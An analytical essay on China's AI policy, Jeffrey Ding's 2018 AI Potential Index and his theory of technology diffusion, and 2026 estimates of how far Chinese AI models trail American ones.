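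The controls have clearly influenced the strategy. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other technologies that China cannot yet fully supply for itself. It wants better manufacturing of advanced chips and a complete set of Chinese hardware and software for AI. Caixin Global (2026) reports that officials have set an earlier deadline, 2027, for securing the supply of core AI technology. According to 經濟通, the planning agency said in May 2026 that it was guiding developers to make their models work better on Chinese chips.

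The government was already concerned about chips in 2017, when the State Council listed high-end chips and core algorithms among the country's weaknesses. Nine years later, in December 2026, the industry ministry still named high-end chips and underlying algorithms as technologies to work on, as 王 and colleagues reported. The 2017 plan also had long passages about putting AI to use, so the shift towards adoption is one of emphasis. The clearest difference is in the targets, which were mostly about research standing and industry size in 2017 and are now about how widely people use AI.

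In the five-year plan, the government promises only feasibility studies for giant computing clusters, which a state-led attempt to overtake the United States would probably need. It also briefly encourages research on routes to general AI, but sets no target or budget for it.

Companies are supposed to lead much of the work. The government wants those that take on national research projects to have more freedom to choose their technical approach, their partners and how they divide the money. It is also considering prizes and subsidies paid only after a project succeeds. In November 2026 a planning official, Ren Zhongbao, said that capable private companies would get support to lead major national research tasks, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This could help companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot if the projects fit what they already want to build. If officials choose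 projects mainly to replace foreign suppliers, these companies may have to assign scarce engineers to problems that do little for their models.

### A promised AI law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, another official at the planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. According to Caixin, he also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The five-year plan also covers managing risk throughout a system's life, including monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses.

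The justice minister had already said in March that the government would speed up research on AI legislation, and a vice minister repeated the commitment in May, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). So the November statement is evidence that the law remains a priority, but it doesn't show that the law is close to being passed.

The promise to cover the whole life cycle could matter more than the timing. China's current rules mostly apply when a company wants to release a model to the public. Standards that begin during development could also cover models still in training or used only internally. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report on the briefing, describes the planned standards as among the most comprehensive guidelines so far for preventing loss of control over increasingly powerful AI.

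Wang told developers to manage risks better and be open about safety hazards, incidents and security flaws. The government plans to reduce the burden on companies through transition periods and "sandboxes", where they can test products under looser rules. It will also keep encouraging open AI development. At the same briefing, Wang promised closer monitoring of jobs at risk from AI and a stronger safety net, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*. He said the government would first try AI in dangerous, dirty or exhausting work, such as mining and disaster relief.

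## What did Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study find?

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) estimated that China's AI capabilities were about half of America's. Ding, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published it that March, eight months after the State Council released the 2017 plan. He grouped eight statistics under four headings, averaged them within each group and then averaged the four results, so readers can redo the calculation and see which assumptions matter.

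Ding, who now teaches political science at George Washington University, also publishes ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI. It had more than 12,000 subscribers in early 2023, according to *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a congressional body. The newsletter reached its 360th issue in May 2026. Ding's *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019) reported that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western AI news within a day or two, while English-speaking readers see little of what Chinese engineers and investors write for one another. He also drew on such material for the 2018 study.

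### Misconceptions about China's AI effort

Ding showed that Chinese ministries and cities were already promoting AI before the 2017 plan, which many Western commentators treated as the start of China's AI effort. In 2016 central planners ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks for strategic industries. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to its list of scientific megaprojects, and a month before the plan came out Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund. Ding traced the general approach, including the megaprojects and the stress on home-grown innovation, to a 2006 science plan. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) dates the top leadership's close attention to AI from 2017. The two accounts are consistent if the plan turned scattered efforts into a national priority.

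Ding also rejected the idea that Beijing runs Chinese AI as a single programme. Four agencies had shared responsibility for an earlier three-year AI plan, but the State Council put the 2017 plan's new office under only one of them, the science ministry, and left out the other three. By the time the office opened in November 2017, 15 government offices were involved. Ding took this as a sign of rivalry, and he had a precedent. While the 2006 plan was being drafted, scientists and officials fell out so badly that some scientists criticised the draft in a special issue of the journal *Nature*. His evidence of rivalry over AI was weaker, since ministries also write their own plans when they are cooperating.

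Ding compared AI with biotechnology, which China had supported with similar tools. No biotech company was nearly as powerful as the internet giants. BGI, China's leading genomics company, raised $81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what Alibaba had raised in its own offering. Companies as rich as Alibaba can pay for their own research and have their own reasons for doing it.

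Five years later, an interviewer asked Ding in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* whether Beijing had tightened its control. He pointed to a recent reform that gave the science ministry more say over the general direction of policy but took away its management of research grants. He expected the tug-of-war to continue.

Ding also found that, contrary to a common belief, people in China were discussing AI safety and ethics. A book by Tencent's research institute and a government-linked academy called for "strong regulations" and went through the Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers had drawn up at a conference in California. But the Chinese discussion had little contact with the Western one. Only one of the more than 150 people at that conference worked at a Chinese institution.

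Ding's reading that the plan called for China's core AI industry to grow tenfold in three years now looks doubtful. He compared the plan's 2020 target of 150 billion yuan with a market researcher's estimate that the industry would produce about 15 billion in 2017. Later official figures suggest roughly 220 billion yuan for 2020, nearly fifteen times the 2017 estimate. A broader official definition of the industry is a more likely explanation than growth that fast, and Ding had warned that the State Council might be using different numbers.

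### Four drivers of AI development

The last misconception Ding addressed was that China was winning. To test it, he divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector.

Ding thought chips might be the hardest part of China's plan. The worst weakness was in graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for images that proved very good at training AI. Four of America's ten leading chip companies specialised in GPUs, but none of China's top ten did. China was more competitive in chips for running finished models, and Huawei had arguably overtaken Apple in AI chips for phones. But Chinese production covered less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and he doubted that China would catch up soon, if ever.

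Ding put China ahead on only one driver, data. Hundreds of millions of people used Chinese apps, and companies and government agencies commonly shared what they collected. But Ding noted that the rules keeping this data inside China also made it harder for Chinese developers to pool data with foreign partners. He also doubted that lax privacy protection would last. One expert's analysis found a Chinese national standard from January 2018 more demanding than the European Union's data protection law.

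In research, Chinese scientists could quickly reproduce the world's best algorithms but did less of the fundamental work. China's share of presentations at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI conference, rose from 12.1% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2015. China had half as many AI researchers as the United States, and they were less experienced. About a quarter had worked for more than ten years, compared with nearly half in the United States.

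Ding described China's commercial AI sector as the world's second largest, about a quarter the size of America's. Of 79 acquisitions of AI companies between 2012 and July 2017, American buyers made 66 and Chinese buyers three, all by Baidu. But the Chinese sector was growing extremely fast, and China's share of global funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

### How the AI Potential Index works

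Ding combined the drivers into the AI Potential Index, which scores a country from 0 to 100 according to its share of the world's AI capabilities. Nobody can observe that share directly, so he used proxy statistics for each driver, choosing only those with figures for both countries.

| Driver | Proxy | China's share of world | US share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
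| Hardware | Funding of companies making FPGA chips, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research and algorithms | AAAI presentations, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial AI sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–16 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
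| Commercial AI sector | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

Each share is a country's figure divided by the world total. China's 39,200 AI experts, for example, were 13.1% of about 300,000 worldwide. Ding then averaged the proxies within each driver. China's hardware score is the average of 4 and 7.6, or 5.8. Finally he averaged the four driver scores, giving each the same weight:

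- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) ÷ 4 = 17.1
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) ÷ 4 = 32.5

Ding rounded these to 17 and 33, which leaves half of the world's AI capabilities to all other countries together.

Averaging in two steps gives the proxies unequal weight. Data has only one proxy, the number of mobile phone users, so that number determines a quarter of the final score. Each of the three commercial proxies determines a twelfth, so the number of mobile phone users counts three times as much as investment in AI companies.

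The commercial score also seems inconsistent with the rest of the study. China's 25.9 is 63% of the American 41.1, although Ding had described China's commercial sector as about a quarter of the size. The discrepancy comes mostly from a single year of start-up funding, 2017, when China's share was 48%. Using its 2016 share of 11.3% instead lowers China's overall score from 17 to 14.

### What happens when the assumptions change

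Ding called the index a first cut and wrote that the exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. He expected readers to adjust the weights. His study contains enough alternative figures to adjust some of the proxies too:

| Version of the index | China | United States | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53% |
| With a rival estimate of investment in AI companies | 19.3 | 33.2 | 58% |
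| With supercomputers as a third hardware proxy | 19.3 | 31.5 | 61% |
| Without the data driver | 16.2 | 41.5 | 39% |
| With hardware as half of the total weight | 13.4 | 37.1 | 36% |
| With data weighted 5.2 times as heavily as each other driver | 18.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

The rival estimate, from a report by Tencent's research institute and the data firm IT Juzi, gives Chinese companies 33.2% of the world's AI funding, five times the share in the figures Ding used, and American companies 51.1%. Using it would raise China's overall score by only about two points, because the funding proxy counts for a twelfth of the score.

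Ding deliberately left out supercomputers because it was unclear whether they were useful for AI. In June 2017 China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest and the United States had 168, but including them would have given China credit for hardware that its AI companies were not using.

Changing the weights makes a bigger difference. Lu Qi, then Baidu's chief operating officer, had argued that China would benefit most from AI because data was the "primary means of production". Ding asked how important data would have to be for that to bring China level. He multiplied the data scores by an unknown number *x*, divided the other scores by *x*, and set the two countries' totals equal:

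20*x* + 48.5/*x* = 5.5*x* + 124.6/*x*

The solution is *x* ≈ 2.29. Data's weight is multiplied by 2.29 and every other driver's weight is divided by it, so data counts about 5.2 times (2.29 × 2.29) as much as each other driver. Ding wrote "over four times", which is true but understates his result. Data then makes up nearly two-thirds of the index, and a reader would need to be very confident in Lu's argument to accept so large a share.

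The index also relies on the number of phone users being a good measure of data, which is its weakest assumption. Ding used phone users because he couldn't find the American share of the world's data, though he had an estimate from the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that China would hold 20% by 2020. If the United States had also held 20%, China's lead in data would disappear and the American score would rise to 36.

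A company with many users can't necessarily train AI on what they do. In 2019 Ding passed on an account by Li Guofei, a well-known Chinese investor who had interviewed people inside Tencent. According to Li, departments there treated customer data as their "private property". The team responsible for WeChat's advertising algorithms was outside the WeChat department and could not see its data. Measured by number of users, Tencent had about as much data as any company in China, but its algorithms still produced imprecise profiles of them.

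The second hardware proxy in Ding's index is the funds raised by two FPGA companies in each country. FPGAs are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and developers used them mainly to run trained models. Ding identified GPUs as the best chips for training and as China's biggest gap, but the index has no separate figure for them. His written judgement is therefore better evidence on hardware than his score.

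### Counting patents, papers and people

Ding wrote in April 2019 that Western observers consistently overestimated Chinese AI. Counts of patents, papers and researchers contribute to these overestimates, and his 2018 study shows several ways such counts can mislead.

By 2014 China had passed the United States in AI patent registrations and in articles on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. But American and British research was still more influential, as measured by the H-index, which combines how many papers researchers publish with how often others cite them. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), China still leads in the number of patents but not in their influence.

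The conference figures in Ding's index are also flawed. The Japanese institute that compiled them counted every co-author, so a presentation by five people could count five times. It also assigned people to countries by their employer's location, so a scientist at Microsoft's large research centre in Beijing would add to China's total while working for an American company. Ding regarded that centre as one of the roots of Chinese AI. It had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large companies in China's technology industry. But its work also benefited Microsoft, so it can't be divided well into national shares.

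Talent counts depend on who qualifies as an expert. The figure of 39,200 for China mainly covers employees of AI companies, while other researchers have counted LinkedIn profiles or conference paper authors. None of these methods distinguishes the few people who can lead a new line of research from the larger group who can apply an existing one. Ding acknowledged that he could not quantify exceptional talent.

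Commentators later misread another number, the parameter count of language models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, found that WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could hardly assess what it could do.

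### Which judgements held up

Ding's doubts about chips have held up best. Current estimates still put the United States far ahead of China in computing power for AI. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* gives the United States about 75% of the world total and China 15%, while Foreign Affairs gives American companies roughly 70% and Chinese companies around 10%.

Ding was also right to warn that the start-up boom could end in a bust. China's lead in start-up funding, with a 48% share in 2017, didn't last. In 2025, private investment in Chinese AI companies was about 4% of the American figure, according to Stanford AI Index numbers reported by Quartz, though these leave out state funds.

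The finding that Chinese research lacked fundamental innovation needs more revision. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a congressional committee about new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot for "attention", the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. Both reduce the computing power and memory a model needs, and other Chinese laboratories have adopted DeepSeek's version. These designs go beyond copying, but they are improvements to the transformer, which came from Google, so they don't show that China now originates as much as the United States.

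China's advantage in data mattered less than Ding's index implied, because the technology changed. In 2018 people expected AI to learn from what users bought, watched and searched for, so a large population of phone users looked like a great asset. Language models learn mostly from text, much of it in English and open to developers in any country. *The Sino-American tech race* lists data, hardware and expertise among the things China was short of for language models, and cites Ding's observation that Baidu trained its ERNIE model on a lot of English material. Ding had already noted in 2018 that future algorithms might need less ready-made data.

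### What the index left out

The study's biggest omission was compute. Ding measured countries' shares of chip production, which are a poor guide to how much computing power their developers can use. Until the United States restricted sales, Chinese companies could buy American chips. Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found only three whose developers said they had trained them without GPUs from Nvidia, the leading American supplier.

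Some Chinese developers used imported chips to match the amount of computation that went into training GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to the work done in one day by a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Yuan 1.0, which the Chinese server maker Inspur released 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, took 4,095. Readers could not tell from a hardware score of 5.8 that this was possible.

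Other developers did run short of compute. Huawei stopped training its 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α model after using about a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Alibaba had planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao concluded that limited compute had hurt the performance of some models.

A better hardware proxy would not have fixed the index. If Asialink's shares of computing power replace both of Ding's hardware figures and nothing else changes, China scores 19 and the United States 40, so China's score is still about half the American one. The problem is that the index averages the drivers with equal weights, which lets a surplus of phone users make up for a shortage of chips. A developer without enough chips can't train a large model, however much data it has. In 2018 there was no agreement on the right weights, and Ding cited a survey of AI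 experts who disagreed widely about how important each driver was. The case for weighting hardware much more heavily became strong only later, when researchers found that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them more.

Ding doesn't think compute explains everything. In 2023 he pointed out that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT depended less on scale than on InstructGPT, a method that uses human ratings to make a model's answers more helpful. He had seen nothing like it among the 26 Chinese models. He suspected that the method required practical know-how that engineers could not get from the published paper.

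He also blamed the way Chinese laboratories were run. Those at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to experiment. As a result, Chinese teams tended to invest in an approach only after someone else had shown that it worked. None of the eight proxies measures that freedom. DeepSeek, backed by a hedge fund, was under less pressure to sell products, but an index like Ding's would have counted it as just one more company among thousands.

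## Why does Ding judge a country by how widely it uses AI?

In 2018 Ding measured what a country puts into AI, such as chips, data and researchers. His later work distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through its firms and institutions. He thinks diffusion capacity decides which countries pull ahead in the long run, and that China has much less of it than its papers and patents suggest.

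Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread the use of AI, although many people expect China to make up for slightly weaker models by using AI more widely.

### Two theories of technological power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues against the usual account, which political scientists call leading-sector theory. It holds that each technological revolution creates a few fast-growing industries, and that the country that dominates them early gains a near-monopoly and overtakes its rivals. Governments that believe this try to make the next breakthrough at home and keep it from leaking abroad.

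Ding thinks the most important technologies are general-purpose ones, which keep improving for a long time, find uses in almost every industry and depend on further inventions by the people who apply them. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding gives the example of electricity, which raised productivity only after people had also improved power generation, reorganised factories and invented appliances such as washing machines. Most of the benefit therefore goes to countries where many ordinary firms make such changes, even if the original technology was invented abroad.

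The changes usually take decades. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. America's productivity boom from computers came only in the 1990s.

Ding argues that some countries adopt new technologies faster because of their "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give large numbers of engineers the skills to apply a new technology. In the first industrial revolution this meant mechanics' institutes with evening lectures, and for computers it meant university degrees in computer science. A country can have some of the world's best scientists and still be short of people who can install and adapt what they invent.

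Drezner, a political scientist, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that there are early signs, such as how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. A study of job advertisements also found that machine learning was more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing or nanotechnology. The objection is serious for the theory in general but much weaker for AI, which people already use for tasks as different as writing software and monitoring blood sugar.

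### The historical cases

Ding's first case is Britain in the first industrial revolution. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped mechanisation and the factory system spread quickly. This fits his theory, but it also fits the older one, because Britain dominated textiles and steam engines too.

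The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a better test because the two theories point to different countries. Germany was known for its chemical industry and its scientists, but the United States had stronger growth. Ding attributes this growth to American success in adapting machine tools to almost every branch of industry and in making interchangeable parts, which are alike enough to be swapped for one another. American firms also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. According to a New Yorker summary on the publisher's page for Ding's book, people usually credit America's rise to steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, but American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in these industries. This is good evidence that a country can take the lead without making most of the breakthroughs, but weaker evidence that engineering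 skills were the reason, because the United States was also larger and had abundant land and raw materials.

In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so by leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, including its service industries.

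David Kang, another reviewer in Drezner and colleagues, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people. Ding replied that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. These two figures can't be on the same measure, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half as many people with 85% of the income would make an economy only about 43% as large. The 71% figure probably reflects the very strong yen of the time. Japan was still a rich and serious rival, but Kang's point is stronger than Ding's reply suggests.

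Kang adds that China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's GDP per head to have an economy of the same size. Ding answers that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. China's GDP is about 65% of America's, so by Ding's measure it is further behind than Japan was at its peak. If the 43% figure is the fairer one for Japan, China has come closer to America than Japan did in total size, though not in efficiency.

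Three cases are a small sample, so Ding also compared training in software engineering with the spread of computers across a larger group of countries. Wei and Solingen also object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions count as effective. Without that, one could conclude that a country's training was good just because a technology spread there. Ding concedes that he leaves this open. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demand for skills, which would count against China, but he presents this as a question for further research.

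### The evidence for a diffusion deficit

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), Ding applied the theory to China, arguing that assessments of Chinese technology rely too much on measures of innovation and should give more weight to diffusion. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he compared China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which was also much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

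In November 2026 an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* made a similar case with some newer figures, according to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a summary in Russian. The first four comparisons below are Ding's and the other three come from that article:

| Indicator | How the countries compare |
|---|---|
| World rank for access to and use of digital technology | China 83rd, United States 16th |
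| Companies' use of cloud computing, 2018 | Over 85% in the United States, less than half that rate in China |
| AI papers written jointly by universities and companies, 2015–19 | More than twice as many in the United States |
| People who work as AI practitioners | More than twice as many in the United States |
| Rank for cloud services among 76 countries, 2022 | China in the lower half, United States 17th |
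| Market for business software | About ten times as large in the United States |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2023–24 | China 38, United States 150 |

Cloud computing matters here because most small firms will rent an AI model over the internet, often as a feature of software they already use, rather than run one on their own machines. Chinese firms make less use of both cloud services and software. In 2013 only 5% of small and medium-sized Chinese companies used cloud hosting, and a 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth had begun projects that use data to improve how they work, for example by making predictions about their supply chains.

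Ding blames some of this on the government. Its internet censorship and its rules on storing data inside China make it harder for small businesses to use foreign cloud services. Large state-owned companies also hesitate to hand their data to any outside provider. He expected censorship to slow generative AI too. In April 2023 regulators drafted a rule that would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, which is nearly impossible when the data is a large part of the internet. They later relaxed some provisions.

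The other bottleneck is a shortage of people with AI skills, which China's labour ministry has put at five million. Chinese universities quickly adopted an AI degree after the education ministry approved one in 2018, but many lack the computers and data to give students practical experience. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, compared with 34,000 in the United States, but this strength in elite training doesn't help much with the shortage, because a provincial manufacturer needs competent engineers more than it needs leading scientists.

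Ding's essay also describes an "implementation gap" in language models. Chinese laboratories released more than 100 of them in the first half of 2023, but the technology news site Leiphone found that many industrial companies did not really use any. The models did badly at specialised industrial tasks and were expensive to adapt, and customers could not tell which was best. Ding acknowledges that heavy use was rare elsewhere too. In an April 2024 survey, only 7% of American and 1% of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT every day.

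The problem for China's leaders is slow growth in total factor productivity, meaning growth in output that more workers or capital can't explain. By one estimate, this growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. Rich countries slowed down too, but China also faces a shrinking workforce. In *The AI Plus initiative*, the consultancy Trivium China expects the share of people over 60 to rise from about 22% to 32.5% by 2035, and it interprets AI Plus as an attempt to keep the economy growing despite this. So Beijing and Ding both see AI as a way to raise productivity, but they disagree about whether a government plan can achieve that.

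This is fairly strong evidence that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt earlier digital technology. It is weaker evidence about how AI will spread, because nearly all the figures predate the spread of language models and most measure the conditions for using AI rather than its use. Some also mainly reflect wealth. The *Foreign Affairs* article attributes America's advantage partly to its higher level of development, and a middle-income country may rank low on many of these measures without being unusually bad at diffusion.

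### What Chinese and American users did in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary people in China have taken up AI very quickly. By December 2025 more than 600 million people, over 40% of the population, were using generative AI, up 142% from about 250 million a year earlier. These figures come from a government-controlled internet agency and appear in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026). In March 2026 crowds gathered in Beijing and Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent created by an Austrian programmer, and Tencent built it into WeChat. Censorship evidently did not stop consumers from taking up chatbots. In a Stanford survey cited in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share.

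None of this contradicts Ding directly. He has always treated consumer technology, such as mobile payments, as an exception to China's slow diffusion. His theory is about productivity, which depends more on what happens inside firms.

The evidence on firms is thinner and mixed. Mondaq's *Beyond Larger Models* reported that the consultancy AlixPartners found Chinese companies had fully integrated AI tools into about 34% of job functions, compared with 30% worldwide. Much of this happens through office platforms, such as Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, which add AI to software that employees already use. That is a plausible way to spread AI despite a weak market for business software. But the 30% is a global average, not a US figure, and executives may mean very different things by "fully integrated".

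*US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey found China strong in AI for the physical world. Ding's older evidence is most outdated on robots. Citing reports from about 2019 and 2020, he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. China now installs roughly twice as many of them per person as the United States. Not all of these robots use AI, but they show that Chinese factories can adopt expensive new equipment fast.

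After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, news outlets reported that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rushing to use its model. Within months, analysts found that the adoption was slow and shallow, according to Minval Politika. Many institutions had bought stand-alone machines with the model already installed and had not connected it to their other software. Small hospitals often lacked systems to collect the data the model needed, and many rural ones still recorded patients' details on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals could add AI to a system they already had. Enthusiasm for OpenClaw also faded as businesses found security flaws and got disappointing results.

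State-owned companies, which Beijing wants to lead the adoption of AI in heavy industry, may have similar trouble. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, only 4.5% of their executives said that efforts to digitise their companies were meeting expectations, and 60% said they were at an early stage.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, accepts Ding's premise that the economic advantage comes from being first to spread AI, and concludes that China is probably ahead. Its evidence is mostly about scale, such as the numbers of Doubao users, Qwen downloads and robot installations. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, is more sceptical. Qian lists diffusion among the supposed Chinese advantages that people use to argue against slowing down American AI, and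 warns that such claims often mistake ambitions for achievements or a few examples for the whole country. The AI Plus targets, for example, are easy to quote as if China had already reached them.

Victor Seow, the historian among the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, asks whose measurements decide what counts as successful adoption. In China, what officially counts depends heavily on which agency is measuring. A company that has given its staff a chatbot and one that has rebuilt its production around AI may both count as adopters, but only the second is likely to be much more productive.

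In his October 2025 reply, Ding still considered the United States "well positioned" to win the race to spread AI, and complained that its leaders were fixated on stopping innovations from leaking to China. He advised them at least not to turn away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. But he offered no new figures on AI adoption, so his reply does little to settle whether the deficit he found in older technologies has carried over to AI.

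China probably leads in the number of people who use AI and in factory equipment, while the United States probably leads in the business software and digital records that make AI easy to add to office work. Ding's claim looks well supported for hospitals, small firms and state companies, but doubtful for manufacturing. Manufacturing is a much larger part of China's economy than of America's, so that exception could matter a lot.

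### If AI can spread itself

Ding's theory rests on technologies that could not help to install themselves. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo and teach workers to use it. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of this work itself, by writing the software that connects a company's old databases, converting paper records, training staff and keeping the system running. A country would then need fewer human engineers to spread AI, and the skill infrastructure at the centre of Ding's theory would matter much less. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI is unique because its "self-replication" could drive diffusion. Ding doesn't take up the question in his reply.

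Automated research could also undermine the theory. If AI systems do most AI research, the leading developer's advantage may grow instead of fading. If they made research five times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A rival country could spend those six months introducing an older model into every factory and still lose to the country with a far better one. On this view, the country with the best AI would win before diffusion, which takes decades, could make a difference.

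The December 2026 Foreign Affairs article *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* describes AI systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. A mathematician has also used AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. AI still works best when a machine can check the answer. That probably makes AI research easier to automate than adoption, because a computer can test whether new code runs faster but can't easily test whether a hospital has reorganised its wards well. If so, models could improve very fast while most firms changed slowly.

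The best reply to the objection is that inventions still have to be put to use, and many of the obstacles have little to do with intelligence. A hospital needs permission to share patient data and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. A factory needs new machines, and a country that wants millions of AI workers needs the chips to run them. The same Foreign Affairs article calls leadership at the frontier "essential but insufficient". It predicts that new discoveries will spread rapidly to America's rivals, leaving Washington only a short time to turn each one into a lasting advantage. The article is about national security, but its argument also applies to economic growth.

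Ding (2023) also allowed for this objection in testimony to the USCC. He said his argument applied less to other ways countries gain influence from technology, such as prestige, and that measures of innovation may be the right ones there. A sudden advantage in cyberattacks or weapons would presumably be another of those ways, since a government could use it without waiting for small businesses to buy new software.

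Even if this objection is right, diffusion is still necessary, but the historical timetable becomes an unreliable guide to how long it will take. If capable AI shortens the process from thirty years to five, the quality of the best models and the number of chips to run them will matter more relative to evening classes for engineers. That would not obviously help China, because the United States has the stronger models. The rural Chinese hospitals with paper records would be a good place to look for early evidence. If AI agents can digitise those records and put them to use within a year or two, with few local engineers, Ding's measures of skills and older technology will be much less useful for forecasting.

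## How far behind are China's best models?

Published estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 run from about six weeks to nine months. Most of the careful ones fall between two and eight months, and an American model tops every general ranking they draw on. The estimates differ partly because Chinese models are much better at some tasks than at others, and partly because testers measure the lag differently.

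### The record since 2023

Epoch AI has kept one of the longest records of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

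Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14 months ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

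Small revisions to model scores can change the estimated lag a lot. In Epoch's May 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost two points higher than before and within one point of o3, which counts as a tie under Epoch's rule. The lag for December 2025 would then be shorter than eight months, although neither model had changed.

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, were on average four months behind closed models. It used a generous rule. It recalculated the scores many times on randomly redrawn test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these reruns. If the open model has to have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

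The studies that found lags of seven months and four months used different rules and different groups of models, so they don't show that the lag fell. Epoch instead compares the four months with an average of three months for open models between 2023 and October 2025, which would mean that the gap grew slightly.

As a rough check, the gap averaged eight points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is about seven months of progress at that pace. That fits the stricter rule better.

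### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the odds of solving a task

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

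CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where a statistician has to judge the pupils and the questions at the same time. It treats each AI model as a pupil and each task as a question, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

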